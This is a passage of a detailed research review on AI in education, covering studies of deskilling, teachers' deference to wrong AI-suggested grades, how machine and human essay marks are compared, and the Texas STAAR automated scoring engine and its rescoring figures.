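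The loss after five months of use also shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, even as the tools improved. The earliest users showed the same trend, so the arrival of different pupils doesn't fully explain it. Pupils or teachers may have been learning to use AI with less harm.

### Whether to start alone

Bastani's tutor protected learning by withholding answers. Another option is to give people the full tool only after they have tried the task themselves. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested how the timing of access affected 393 people. Each played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a dispute over polluted water. They had seven documents, some unreliable or irrelevant, and had to write an essay defending their decision.

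Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes for the task. Within each time limit, some could use an LLM throughout, some only for the first third, some only for the last third, and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing the documents and for judging how trustworthy those documents were. They lost points for made-up content, writing errors and repetition.

| Access to the LLM | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
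|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the LLM from the start did best. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored about a point higher than those who began with the LLM, but chance could explain the difference between any two of these four groups. There is stronger evidence that extra time helped people far more if they started alone. The additional 20 minutes raised scores by 3.9 points for people who got the LLM late and by only 0.7 for those who had it early.

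The essay measures how well people did the task, and some of them still had the LLM while they finished it. Afterwards they had to summarise the documents from memory, which is a better test of what they learned. Among those with 30 minutes, people who never had the LLM scored 3.0 out of 7, those who got it late scored 2.6, and those who had it throughout scored 2.0. Starting alone may therefore have helped people remember more than having the LLM throughout, but the evidence for this is weak.

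A maths experiment by Kumar and colleagues, which Zhi and colleagues cite, provides some support for this. An LLM's explanations helped students most in a later test if they had tried the problems first. Late access to the LLM also made the councillors' essays more balanced than those of people who never had it. Eight people with 30 minutes argued only against the offer until the LLM became available, then added an average of about two arguments for the offer. A colleague's second opinion can have a similar effect.

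The case for withholding answers is the stronger of the two, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the tutor at random and tested pupils without it. Marking software that hides its mark until the teacher has entered hers would combine both approaches, but it would slow her down. A teacher with two hours to mark 120 essays has one minute for each. Her situation is closer to that of the councillors who had 10 minutes, and they wrote their worst essays when they were given the LLM late. Schools that want teachers to learn from marking in this way would have to give them fewer essays or more time.

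### From learners to professionals

None of these experiments tested whether established experts got worse at their jobs, the question the colonoscopy studies addressed. In the model of the underwriter's skill, they mostly concern how much an hour of practice teaches (λ), and they provide no estimate of how fast an established skill fades (δ).

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in the evidence, which could miss experts whose skills slowly decline. Records of AI use at work come mostly from skilled workers but don't measure whether their abilities change, while controlled studies measure ability but mostly involve students and novices.

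The same paper points out that people can be experts in one part of their work and learners in another. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ and Anthropic both describe the group as mostly junior. At every level of experience, those with AI scored lower on average than those without it. Similarly, a teacher in her twentieth year becomes a learner again when the exam board introduces a new kind of question. If she lets a chatbot mark the first few sets, she may learn the new standard more slowly, even if she still marks the old questions well.

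Most of these results do not show never-skilling, even for beginners. A programmer who scores 50% after an hour has learned less than he might have, but he can learn the rest next week. He is never-skilled only if he doesn't, perhaps because the tool is always there. The best evidence that such a shortfall can last and grow comes from the Chinese entrance exams, but they concern teenagers whose homework was meant to teach them something, whereas people at work often learn while trying to get something else done.

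The experiments also used chatbots that respond only when asked a question. Newer AI agents can carry out a whole task from one instruction, and Shen and Tamkin predict that these agents will reduce learning further, because they leave the learner even less to do. But a better model could also be a better tutor. Which effect is stronger will probably depend on what the learner asks for.

### Trainee teachers

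Trainee teachers are the teachers most like the people in these experiments. They are learning to judge essays while trying to get through them, and they may be using a general-purpose chatbot. If the results for programming also hold for marking, trainees will produce acceptable marks from their first week but be slow to learn how to spot a bad mark.

Most research on trainees describes how they use AI. In *From Prompts to Practice*, about three-quarters of 103 trainees on school placements said they had used chatbots for tasks related to lesson planning. Only 13% of those sent the survey answered it, and keen users may have been more likely to reply. *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Collaborative Lesson Planning* (2025) found that trainees treated AI mainly as a source of information. It helped them analyse and create early in planning, but contributed less as they revised. Cheah,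 Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Preservice teachers' prompting practices and decision-making*, studied the chat histories of 16 trainees and interviewed them. None of these studies compares how well trainees who learned with AI and trainees who learned without it can work unaided.

In the most relevant experiment, *AI-Assisted Lesson Planning and Teacher Development*, Torki, Rahimi Esfahani and Kiyoumarsi (2025) randomly divided 42 qualified teachers of English at private language institutes in Iran into two groups. One group received structured training in planning lessons with ChatGPT, while the other planned in the usual way. At the end, everyone wrote a lesson plan without ChatGPT. The teachers who had trained with it improved more in critical thinking, creativity and the overall quality of their plans, as judged against rubrics.

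This result, from a direct test of unassisted performance, is the opposite of what the deskilling argument predicts. But the training also included guided reflection and repeated revision, which the other teachers didn't get. Sessions like these might have improved the trained teachers' planning just as much without AI. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give both groups the sessions and only one group ChatGPT. The result is also weak evidence about trainees who type in a topic and teach whatever ChatGPT returns.

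For marking, a trial could assign trainees to three groups for a year. One would mark alone, another would see the AI's mark before choosing their own, and the third would choose a mark first and then compare it with the AI's. At the end, all the trainees would mark the same essays unaided. Researchers should then test them again after another year in which everyone marks without AI. If those who saw the AI's marks first are behind on the first test but have caught up by the second, the tool only delayed their learning, whereas a gap that remains would be a much more serious loss.

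## Experiments on whether teachers correct wrong AI grades

Schools that let software suggest marks usually count on teachers to catch the wrong ones. Several experiments have tested whether people catch such errors.

### The Greek experiment

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher read one pupil's exercise in the subject she taught, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had.

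The suggested grade of 5 was always wrong. About half the teachers saw an exercise with four of its five parts right, which deserved 8, so the suggestion was harsh. The rest saw one with only one part right, which deserved 2, so the suggestion was lenient. A computer randomly chose the label and the direction of the error. A checklist beside the exercise showed which parts were right, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting before they entered their own.

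Goulas and colleagues measured what they call the grading fairness gap:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

If a teacher awards 6 when 8 is fair, her gap is |6 − 8| = 2. If she had left the mark at 5, the gap would have been 3. Marks that are too high count the same as marks that are too low, so a 10 would also give a gap of 2.

| | Harsh 5 (work worth 8) | Lenient 5 (work worth 2) |
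|---|---|---|
| Average gap, "colleague" label | 1.39 | 1.94 |
| Average gap, "AI" label | 1.59 | 1.82 |
| Adjusted difference, AI minus colleague | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| 95% interval | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

When the suggested mark was too low, teachers left a 22% larger gap between their own mark and the correct one if they thought the suggestion came from an AI. This belief made no significant difference when the suggested mark was too high.

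The 22% is the adjusted difference (0.302 points) divided by the average gap under the "colleague" label (1.386). The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Comparing teachers within the same subject and county raises the estimate to 0.26, and adjusting for differences such as age, education and how generously they had marked an earlier exercise raises it to 0.30. Despite random assignment, the group that saw the AI label probably included, by chance, slightly more teachers who would have corrected the mark anyway, which hid part of the label's effect. The regression also gives more weight to counties where both labels were well represented. The interval around the adjusted figure includes 0.20, so the two estimates don't conflict.

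The label mattered much less than the wrong mark seems to have. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh 5, nearly half of the three-point error remained. About two-thirds of the lenient error remained. Monash Business School, where Megalokonomou works, reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whatever the label, though they corrected them poorly.

Goulas and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has already seen. The averages fit that explanation, since teachers gave roughly 6.5 to work worth 8 and 3.9 to work worth 2, both closer to 5 than the fair mark. But every teacher saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how far from the fair mark they would have been without one. Some teachers may avoid marks near the ends of the scale, and others may have been generous on purpose. In their comments at the end,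 teachers asked whether an AI could allow for a pupil's illness or difficult home life. A teacher who gives a discouraged pupil 4 instead of 2 is 2 points from the fair mark but may be exercising good professional judgement.

### How firm the contrast is

The difference between harsh and lenient marks is the most surprising part of the result, and I would give it less weight than the finding that the AI's suggested marks influenced teachers' marks.

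The interval for lenient marks includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a combined analysis, Goulas and colleagues found a significant difference between the two effects. But a simple calculation from the separate estimates, which treats the two sets of teachers as independent, suggests that chance would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time.

The researchers had registered their plan in advance as *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024). The plan called for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and did not mention harsh or lenient errors. The researchers must have decided to vary the direction of the error before teachers took part, since a computer assigned it. The public plan doesn't show which comparison they expected to matter.

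For harsh marks, the AI label had its largest effects among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers confident with technology (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). Among their counterparts, the effect was small enough to be due to chance. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls it "counterintuitive and concerning" that the teachers most likely to adopt AI early deferred to it most. The paper interprets these differences more cautiously because the intervals for some of the groups overlap. Finding a clear effect among younger teachers but not among older ones doesn't establish that the two groups differ.

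### Why teachers might defer to a grader they distrust

After entering a mark, each teacher rated the supposed grader's ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and understanding on a scale from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. For perceived ability, the calculation is:

indirect effect = change in perceived ability due to the AI label × change in the gap per point of perceived ability

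For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 points, or 73% of the total effect of 0.300. Perceived responsibility accounted for 0.143 points, or just under half. The two shares add up to more than 100% because teachers who thought a grader was able also tended to think it was responsible.

Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers leave a strict AI's marks alone because it seems competent. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou told Monash. But the same teachers, on average, rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the mediation result. The indirect effect is positive only if the AI label's effect on perceived ability has the same sign as perceived ability's effect on the gap. If the label lowered perceived ability, then teachers who thought less of the grader must have left larger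 gaps, which is the reverse of the proposed explanation. Adjusting for subject, county and the other variables might change the sign of the label's effect, but nothing in the averages indicates that it does.

Teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, but the gap was smaller when the grading was harsh. The smaller gap could help explain why they treated a harsh AI differently from a lenient one, but not why they deferred to it more than to an equally harsh colleague, whom they still rated as more able.

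The order of the questions is also a problem, because a teacher who has just let a 5 stand may justify her decision by rating the grader as competent. Goulas and colleagues therefore call the analysis suggestive. Megalokonomou was blunter about the puzzle, saying "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant" in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026).

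Teachers can also defer to an AI grader without thinking highly of it. A teacher might assume that a strict program has applied a rule she doesn't know about, or that her school wants the program's marks left alone. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

### Deference is not yet deskilling

The Greek teachers needed almost no marking skill because the checklist already gave a judgement on each part of the answer, so poor skill can't explain why the AI label changed their marks. The researchers also didn't test anyone's unassisted marking over time. The typical teacher spent about seven minutes on the whole survey and marked one short exercise under the AI or colleague label, which is far too little to weaken a skill.

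Deference could still lead to deskilling. A teacher who enters the AI's 5 without first deciding on her own mark gets less practice at grading, and after two years she may no longer recognise an 8. Once her judgement is no better than the AI's, she has more reason to accept its suggestions, and she practises even less. More errors then get through, as in the underwriter's case.

The checklist also makes it hard to predict whether teachers would correct wrong AI marks on real essays. Without a checklist, a teacher has to work out for herself that a mark is wrong, and she may rely more on the AI's suggested mark when she is tired or short of time. But a longer essay might lead her to form her own view.

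### Marking with and without a suggestion

Examiners were anchoring on earlier marks long before AI. AQA's *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* summarises an experiment that Roger Murphy published in 1979. Two senior examiners re-marked 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. Removing the marks and comments considerably changed how closely the examiners agreed with the original marks.

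Vidal Rodeiro, in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, also found that examiners agreed more with the first mark when they could see it. Her study used English and Classical Greek papers from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. She notes that the examiners may have been learning from the first examiner's notes rather than copying the mark. But the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, in *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE*, warns that visible notes may influence a second examiner to agree with the first, which would defeat the purpose of marking twice. For the same reason, a teacher's agreement with an AI mark she has already seen is poor evidence that the mark is right.

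Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, included the comparison that the Greek experiment lacked. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. Everyone judged some examples alone and others with a label from an AI that was right 80% of the time. On the examples that the AI got wrong, the tutors' error rate was 52% without the label and 66% with it. The other participants' error rate rose from 54% to 76%.

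This is stronger evidence that wrong suggestions cause errors, although people spent only about seven seconds on each example and judging praise is simpler than marking an essay. The AI's help still raised accuracy slightly overall. The tutors were more likely than the others to reject its wrong labels, but also more likely to reject its correct ones, and both groups would have scored higher if they had accepted every label. Every suggestion in the Greek experiment was wrong, so participants who distrusted all of them would have appeared to show good judgement.

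Correcting a suggestion also takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. People made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Marking software could similarly discourage teachers from correcting marks if accepting a mark takes one click but changing it requires a written reason.

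In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Greek result, because Goulas and colleagues compared similar teachers who were shown different labels. Among the Greek teachers who saw lenient marks, those with a lower opinion of the grader also corrected more.

Two later trials should fill some of the gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to give about 1,500 teachers either no suggestion, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short explanation. Some of the AI marks would be right and others wrong, so the trial could also show whether teachers reject correct marks.

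*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 3,000 teachers would mark a real handwritten script under different pupils' names. A third would work alone, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant trained to be either fair or harsh. No assistant is trained to be lenient, so the trial can't test whether teachers resist leniency more than harshness. The registry lists no results for either trial, and in August 2026 Monash still described the work on bias as a future project.

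### Marking before seeing the suggestion

The exam research supports software that hides its mark until teachers have entered their own. In Vidal Rodeiro's study, hiding the first mark did not slow examiners, who marked five or six scripts an hour either way. But those examiners had to mark every script in full, so the result may not hold for a teacher who now skims an essay and approves the AI's mark.

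Tests with AI are less conclusive. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) describes a pilot in Beijing in which ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 essays, then saw an AI's marks and explanations and could revise their own. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the trainees' agreement with the official marks rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers' agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77, which could be due to chance. The AI's own marks scored 0.73, so the trainees would have been closer to the official marks if they had copied the AI. All the teachers marked the essays before seeing the AI's marks, so the pilot can't show whether marking first helped.

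In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues asked 59 trainee teachers to predict pupils' final grades from facts such as absences and earlier results. Those who decided before seeing the AI's prediction were no more accurate than those who saw it first, and they were less confident. But predicting a grade from a few facts is quite different from reading an essay, and a study this small could miss a modest benefit from deciding first.

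Research outside teaching is also mixed. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to an answer first, or otherwise interrupting automatic acceptance, reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three such measures failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think harder about an AI's plans and drafts. People missed the fewest errors with a measure focused on assumptions and the most with one based on "what if" questions.

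Marking an essay before seeing the AI's mark would keep a teacher in practice even if it didn't make her defer less to the AI, provided she reads the essay properly and doesn't enter a rough guess just to reveal the AI's mark.

### Explanations, confidence scores and training

A written explanation can make a wrong AI label more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues added written reasons to the AI's labels, tutors were wrong on 75% of the examples that the AI had misjudged, up from 66% with the label alone. Highlighting the relevant words had no such effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both made the task take longer.

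The summary in *AI Watchdog* suggests that explanations might work when checking the AI's answer takes less effort than doing the task alone. Across five studies with 731 people, they reduced over-reliance only under that condition. A teacher can quickly check an explanation that points to a missing unit in a maths answer, but has to read the essay to check a claim that its argument loses focus.

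In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) tested explanations of the easier kind with 14 teachers of primary maths. Their system shows how it awarded each mark, either step by step or in a summary. They report a likelihood ratio of 11.5 with the steps and 4.6 with the summary. This ratio compares how often people reach a judgement when it is right with how often they reach it when it is wrong. If right and wrong marks were equally common, such a judgement would be right about 92% of the time with the steps and 82% with the summary. These figures are uncertain because the study had so few teachers.

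The system also labels its confidence in each mark as high or low, which affected whether teachers were willing to leave the marking to it. The experienced teachers in Beijing rated confidence scores the most helpful feature of their tool, at 4.8 out of 5. On essays where the AI's confidence was low, the teachers' marks agreed with the official marks better than the AI's did (0.68 against 0.55), so teachers could use the scores to find essays where they could help. But a teacher who checks only those essays will miss errors the AI made with high confidence, which were 22% of an AI's marking errors in earlier work cited by Uma and colleagues. The teacher would also need to check some of the high-confidence marks, ideally a random sample.

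Megalokonomou is developing a training programme that shows teachers when their own judgement is likely to be wrong, because she thinks it isn't enough to tell them that AI can be wrong. Nobody has yet reported whether the programme works. The Greek design would be a good basis for a test. A random half of the teachers would take the course, and all of them would mark work some months later. The test should include correct AI suggestions as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a course that only taught teachers to reject every suggestion would appear to work.

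## Comparisons of machine and human marks, in research and in state exams

Teachers often let wrong AI marks stand. The more marks the AI gets wrong, the more harm this does and the more human marking skill schools still need. Researchers usually test marking software on work that people have already marked, and measure how closely the two sets of marks agree.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a teacher marks five essays on a scale from 0 to 6, and three tools mark the same essays.

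| Essay | Teacher | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Exact agreement | | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays to which the machine and the human marker give the same mark. Tool C has the highest exact agreement, although it gave the best essay in the class a 1.

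Rank correlation measures how closely two markers agree on the order of the essays. It is 1 for an identical order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a reversed order. Tool A has a perfect rank correlation with the teacher even though every mark it gives is exactly one mark higher than the teacher's.

Quadratic weighted kappa squares each disagreement, so a gap of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the result with what chance would produce:

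kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two marks for the same essay ÷ average squared gap between every teacher's mark and every tool's mark)

Tool B is off by one mark on the first and last essays, so its average squared gap is 2/5, or 0.4. Pairing each of the teacher's five marks with each of the tool's five gives 25 pairs, with an average squared gap of 2.8. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/2.8, or 0.86. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Tool C's single large mistake lowers its kappa to 0.20.

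Tool A's fault is the easiest to fix, since the teacher can subtract one mark from every score. Tool B has the highest kappa, but it marks the best pupil too low and the weakest too high, and a teacher who looked only at the average mark would miss this. None of these measures can show whether the teacher or the tool was right.

### How closely people agree

Human markers disagree with each other too. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite Dracup's 1997 study of a British psychology degree, in which correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. In Laming's 1990 study, pairs of university examiners marked answers without seeing each other's marks, and the correlations between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

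These figures limit how closely any machine can match a human marker. If two equally good markers correlate at 0.6 because each makes random errors, a machine that marked every essay perfectly would still correlate with either of them at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. The shortfall of 0.23 would be due entirely to the human marker's errors.

Two experts independently mark each essay in Estonia's national school-leaving exam, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.5% of essays needed a third expert in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Few pupils appealed, but 51% of the 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of the 96 in 2024 led to a higher score. Pupils presumably appeal when they have a good case, so a smaller share of all marks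 would probably rise on review. Still, some pupils receive a mark that another reading would change, even with two trained experts and a detailed rubric.

### Three universities, three models

Corsi and colleagues collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had marked as part of students' degrees. In March 2026 they had three LLMs (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) mark the same work. They gave the models no marked examples, which is how a lecturer would normally use a chatbot. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best prompt for each model, then tested those prompts on the other 608.

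| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest kappa, any method | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Highest rank correlation, single model | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Same degree class as the human mark, models' weighted average | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average gap from the human mark (out of 100), models' weighted average | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

At Cambridge, the best model agreed with the human marks about as well as some pairs of human markers agree with each other. At the other two universities, its correlation with the human marks was just below the lowest published figure for agreement between human markers. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models' averaged mark would have put about two-thirds of assignments in a different degree class.

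The models behaved like Tool B. They marked work that staff had placed below 50 almost 12 points too high, and first-class work (70 or above) about 12 points too low. They were most accurate on work in the low 60s. When the human marks for two assignments were 10 points apart, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average.

Some of this compression would appear even if the models marked perfectly. An essay with a very high mark is often both well written and generously marked, so a more accurate marker would on average give it a lower mark. If the marks of two human markers correlate at 0.6, essays that one of them marked 10 points apart would on average be only 6 points apart when marked by a perfect machine. At 0.47, the lowest published correlation, the gap would be 4.7 points. The models' gap was even smaller, so human inconsistency is unlikely to explain all of the compression.

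Compression is also hard to remove. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks in the middle did not improve any model's marking. Corsi and colleagues then stretched the marks mathematically to match the spread of the human ones. This raised kappa, but it also magnified the models' mistakes, so the marks were further from the human marks on average. Correcting a model that was too harsh overall was easier. Adding 3.9 points to every mark from Claude cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7.

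Averaging the three models' marks was no more accurate than using the best single model at each university, because the models mostly made the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would have expected if the errors were independent. The models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. A teacher who uses a second chatbot to check the first one's mark may therefore miss an error that both make.

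The models' marks also depended more than the human marks on how students wrote. Measures such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' averaged marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Averaging exaggerates this difference somewhat, but the figure was at least 32% for each individual model. Complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable association with the human marks. Students who learned this could raise their marks by writing longer sentences, and markers who still read the essays would be best placed to notice.

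It isn't clear why the models did so much worse at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Marks there covered a wider range, with more at the extremes, where the models do badly, but that accounted for only about an eighth of the difference in average error. The assignments may have been harder for a machine to judge. The human marks may also have been less consistent, which would make any machine look worse. Each assignment had only one final mark, so Corsi and colleagues couldn't test that explanation.

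They advise universities to test any marking tool on their own students' work, and to test it again whenever the model changes. These tests require people who can mark that work well without the tool. A department that has stopped marking would have no reliable marks to compare with the next model's.

### Why other studies report closer agreement

Karjus and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in Estonia. They had models from OpenAI and Google mark 1,545 essays from 2024 trial exams, using the official rubric. The models performed comparably to human raters, and their scores tended to fall within the human range.

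The Estonian task was narrower than the UK one. Every pupil in a year group wrote the same kind of short essay, which was scored from 0 to 3 on each of nine criteria. Several of these, such as spelling and punctuation, depend largely on counting mistakes. The UK assignments came from 50 different modules, and each received one mark out of 100. Some Estonian pupils also didn't take the trial seriously and wrote little more than a title. The researchers kept these essays in the data, which probably raised the measured agreement, because a title alone is easy to recognise as worth zero.

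It can also be easy for a machine's score to fall within the range of human scores. In the most extreme case, one assessor gave an essay 19 points out of 27 and the other gave it 0, so any machine score from 0 to 19 would have been within the range.

The highest figure comes from *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026), a study of a handwritten midterm exam in computer graphics at a Saudi university. Claude marked 60 papers, written in a mixture of Arabic and English, in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi also marked 20 of the papers, and the two sets of totals for those 20 had a correlation of 0.97.

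This was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Corsi and colleagues tested, so a better model can't explain the better result. The exam had seven questions worth 20 marks in total, some of them multiple choice, and Claude had a detailed marking scheme. With several questions, a mark too many on one can cancel a mark too few on another in the total. Claude did worst on drawings, and it sometimes gave credit for the right keywords when the student had shown no understanding of them.

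The two results are also closer than the correlations suggest. Claude was out by an average of 0.85 marks in 20, or about 4 in 100, while its average error at the UK universities was 6 to 8 in 100. A correlation depends on how much students' marks vary as well as on the size of the errors. If some students score 5 and others 19, an error of one mark hardly affects their order, but it can easily change the order if everyone scores between 12 and 15. AlGhamdi was the only human marker and taught the course, so the study can't show whether a colleague would have agreed with AlGhamdi or with Claude.

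A school could keep only the marks that software is likely to get right, so the average error doesn't show how much marking the school could hand over. AlGhamdi describes a study of this approach by Kortemeyer and colleagues, in which GPT-5 marked a calculus exam in Zurich. Keeping only the marks that passed a strict confidence test raised the variation shared by the AI and human marks from 85% to 95%, but left about 70% of the items to human markers. In an earlier physics exam there, an older model was right about 95% of the time when it passed a student, but it identified only about half of those who should have passed. People would have had to re-mark the papers of everyone it failed.

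OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these studies, and these may well judge arguments better and bunch their marks less. But some of the disagreement may come from local standards that no model can infer without examples. Staff in a department decide what deserves a 72 partly from their memory of past essays, so a model needs some of those essays with their marks, and someone has to choose the examples and mark them well.

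### The Texas engine

Texas supplies many such examples to its automated scoring engine, which has scored most of the written answers in the state's STAAR exams since December 2023.

In spring 2024 the engine alone scored about 72% of 9.7 million answers in reading and writing, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. People scored the rest without seeing the engine's scores, so those scores couldn't influence them the way a suggested mark influences teachers. The human scores replaced the engine's.

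On short answers in a random sample, two human scorers agreed exactly 85% of the time, and the engine matched the human score 87% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the engine, because an expert had already settled some of the disagreements in the human scores used for it. But the engine showed no sign of being less consistent than people on this kind of question.

Essays are harder for the engine to score. On the tenth-grade essay, the engine and the human scorers gave the same mark for quality of ideas, on a scale of 0 to 6, in only half the cases, and they differed by more than one point in 12%. Kappa was still 0.87, above the state's minimum of 0.70 for these essays, because most of the gaps were small compared with the differences between pupils. A system can therefore comfortably pass the state's test while thousands of pupils receive a score at least two points away from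 the one a human scorer would have given.

The state argues that the engine saves money, staff and time. In *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026), an agency spokesman estimates that scoring the essays by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. About 3.2 million students took the reading exams in spring 2026, so if all the money went on those exams, the extra cost would be roughly $5 or $6 a student. Whether that is worth spending depends on what else the money could buy and how much more accurate the scores would be. The agreement between human scorers suggests that the gain in accuracy on short answers would be small.

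### Reading the rescoring figures

School districts have become less willing to accept the scores. They can ask for a person to rescore an answer, and rescoring requests for reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. After the latest reviews, the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores. Menchaca reports that the engine had originally given 58% of these scores and people the other 42%.

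The engine scored about 72% of answers in 2024. If it scored the same share in 2026, and its scores were as likely to rise on review as human ones, it should have accounted for about 72% of the increases. It accounted for 58%, so this figure does not show that the engine makes more mistakes than people do.

This also doesn't show that the engine is better. People score the answers on which the engine has low confidence, and these are often on the border between two scores, where a second reader is most likely to disagree. Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many of the rescored answers the engine originally scored, which the published figures don't include. Suppose that all 13,300 increases came from the 64,489 requests.

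| Share of rescored answers first scored by the engine | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 75% | 16% | 35% |

The engine looks worse than people in the first row and much better in the last. Even the correct row wouldn't give the error rate for all answers, because districts choose which ones to send. A district pays $50 if the score doesn't change, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), so it has good reason to pick answers that look underscored or pupils just short of a higher level. The state also rescored longer answers automatically when a pupil was one point short.

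At the other extreme, San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of all the written reading answers had their scores changed. This figure isn't an error rate either, because nobody asked for a review of most answers. Some districts didn't take part in the rescoring, so a pupil there with an unfairly low score would have kept it.

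Ordinary disagreement between readers probably explains some of the increases. When a district picks the answers it thinks scored too low, a second reader who is no better than the first will still raise some of them. This explanation is less convincing for Dallas in 2025. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that 85% of roughly 450 third-grade tests came back with higher scores, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of a maximum of about ten. Dallas may have chosen the most suspicious cases, but it still found about 180 children for whom either the first or the second score was badly wrong. A random sample of third-grade essays, each read by several experts, would show how common such cases are.

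A separate correction in September 2026 affected more students and had nothing to do with the engine. The state gave extra credit to about 27,200 students for very short typed answers, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). Experts had reviewed answers that didn't fit the original scoring rules, and an official gave the example of a student who wrote "ferst" for "first". Simple rules can also fail on a large scale, and people who knew what the question was testing had to decide that the spelling didn't matter.

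### Who will do the rescoring

People did all the rescoring in Texas, but the Texas Tribune reported that the state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, after hiring about 6,000 in 2023. If the scoring engine failed, or a court or the legislature banned it, the state would have to find and train several thousand people quickly.

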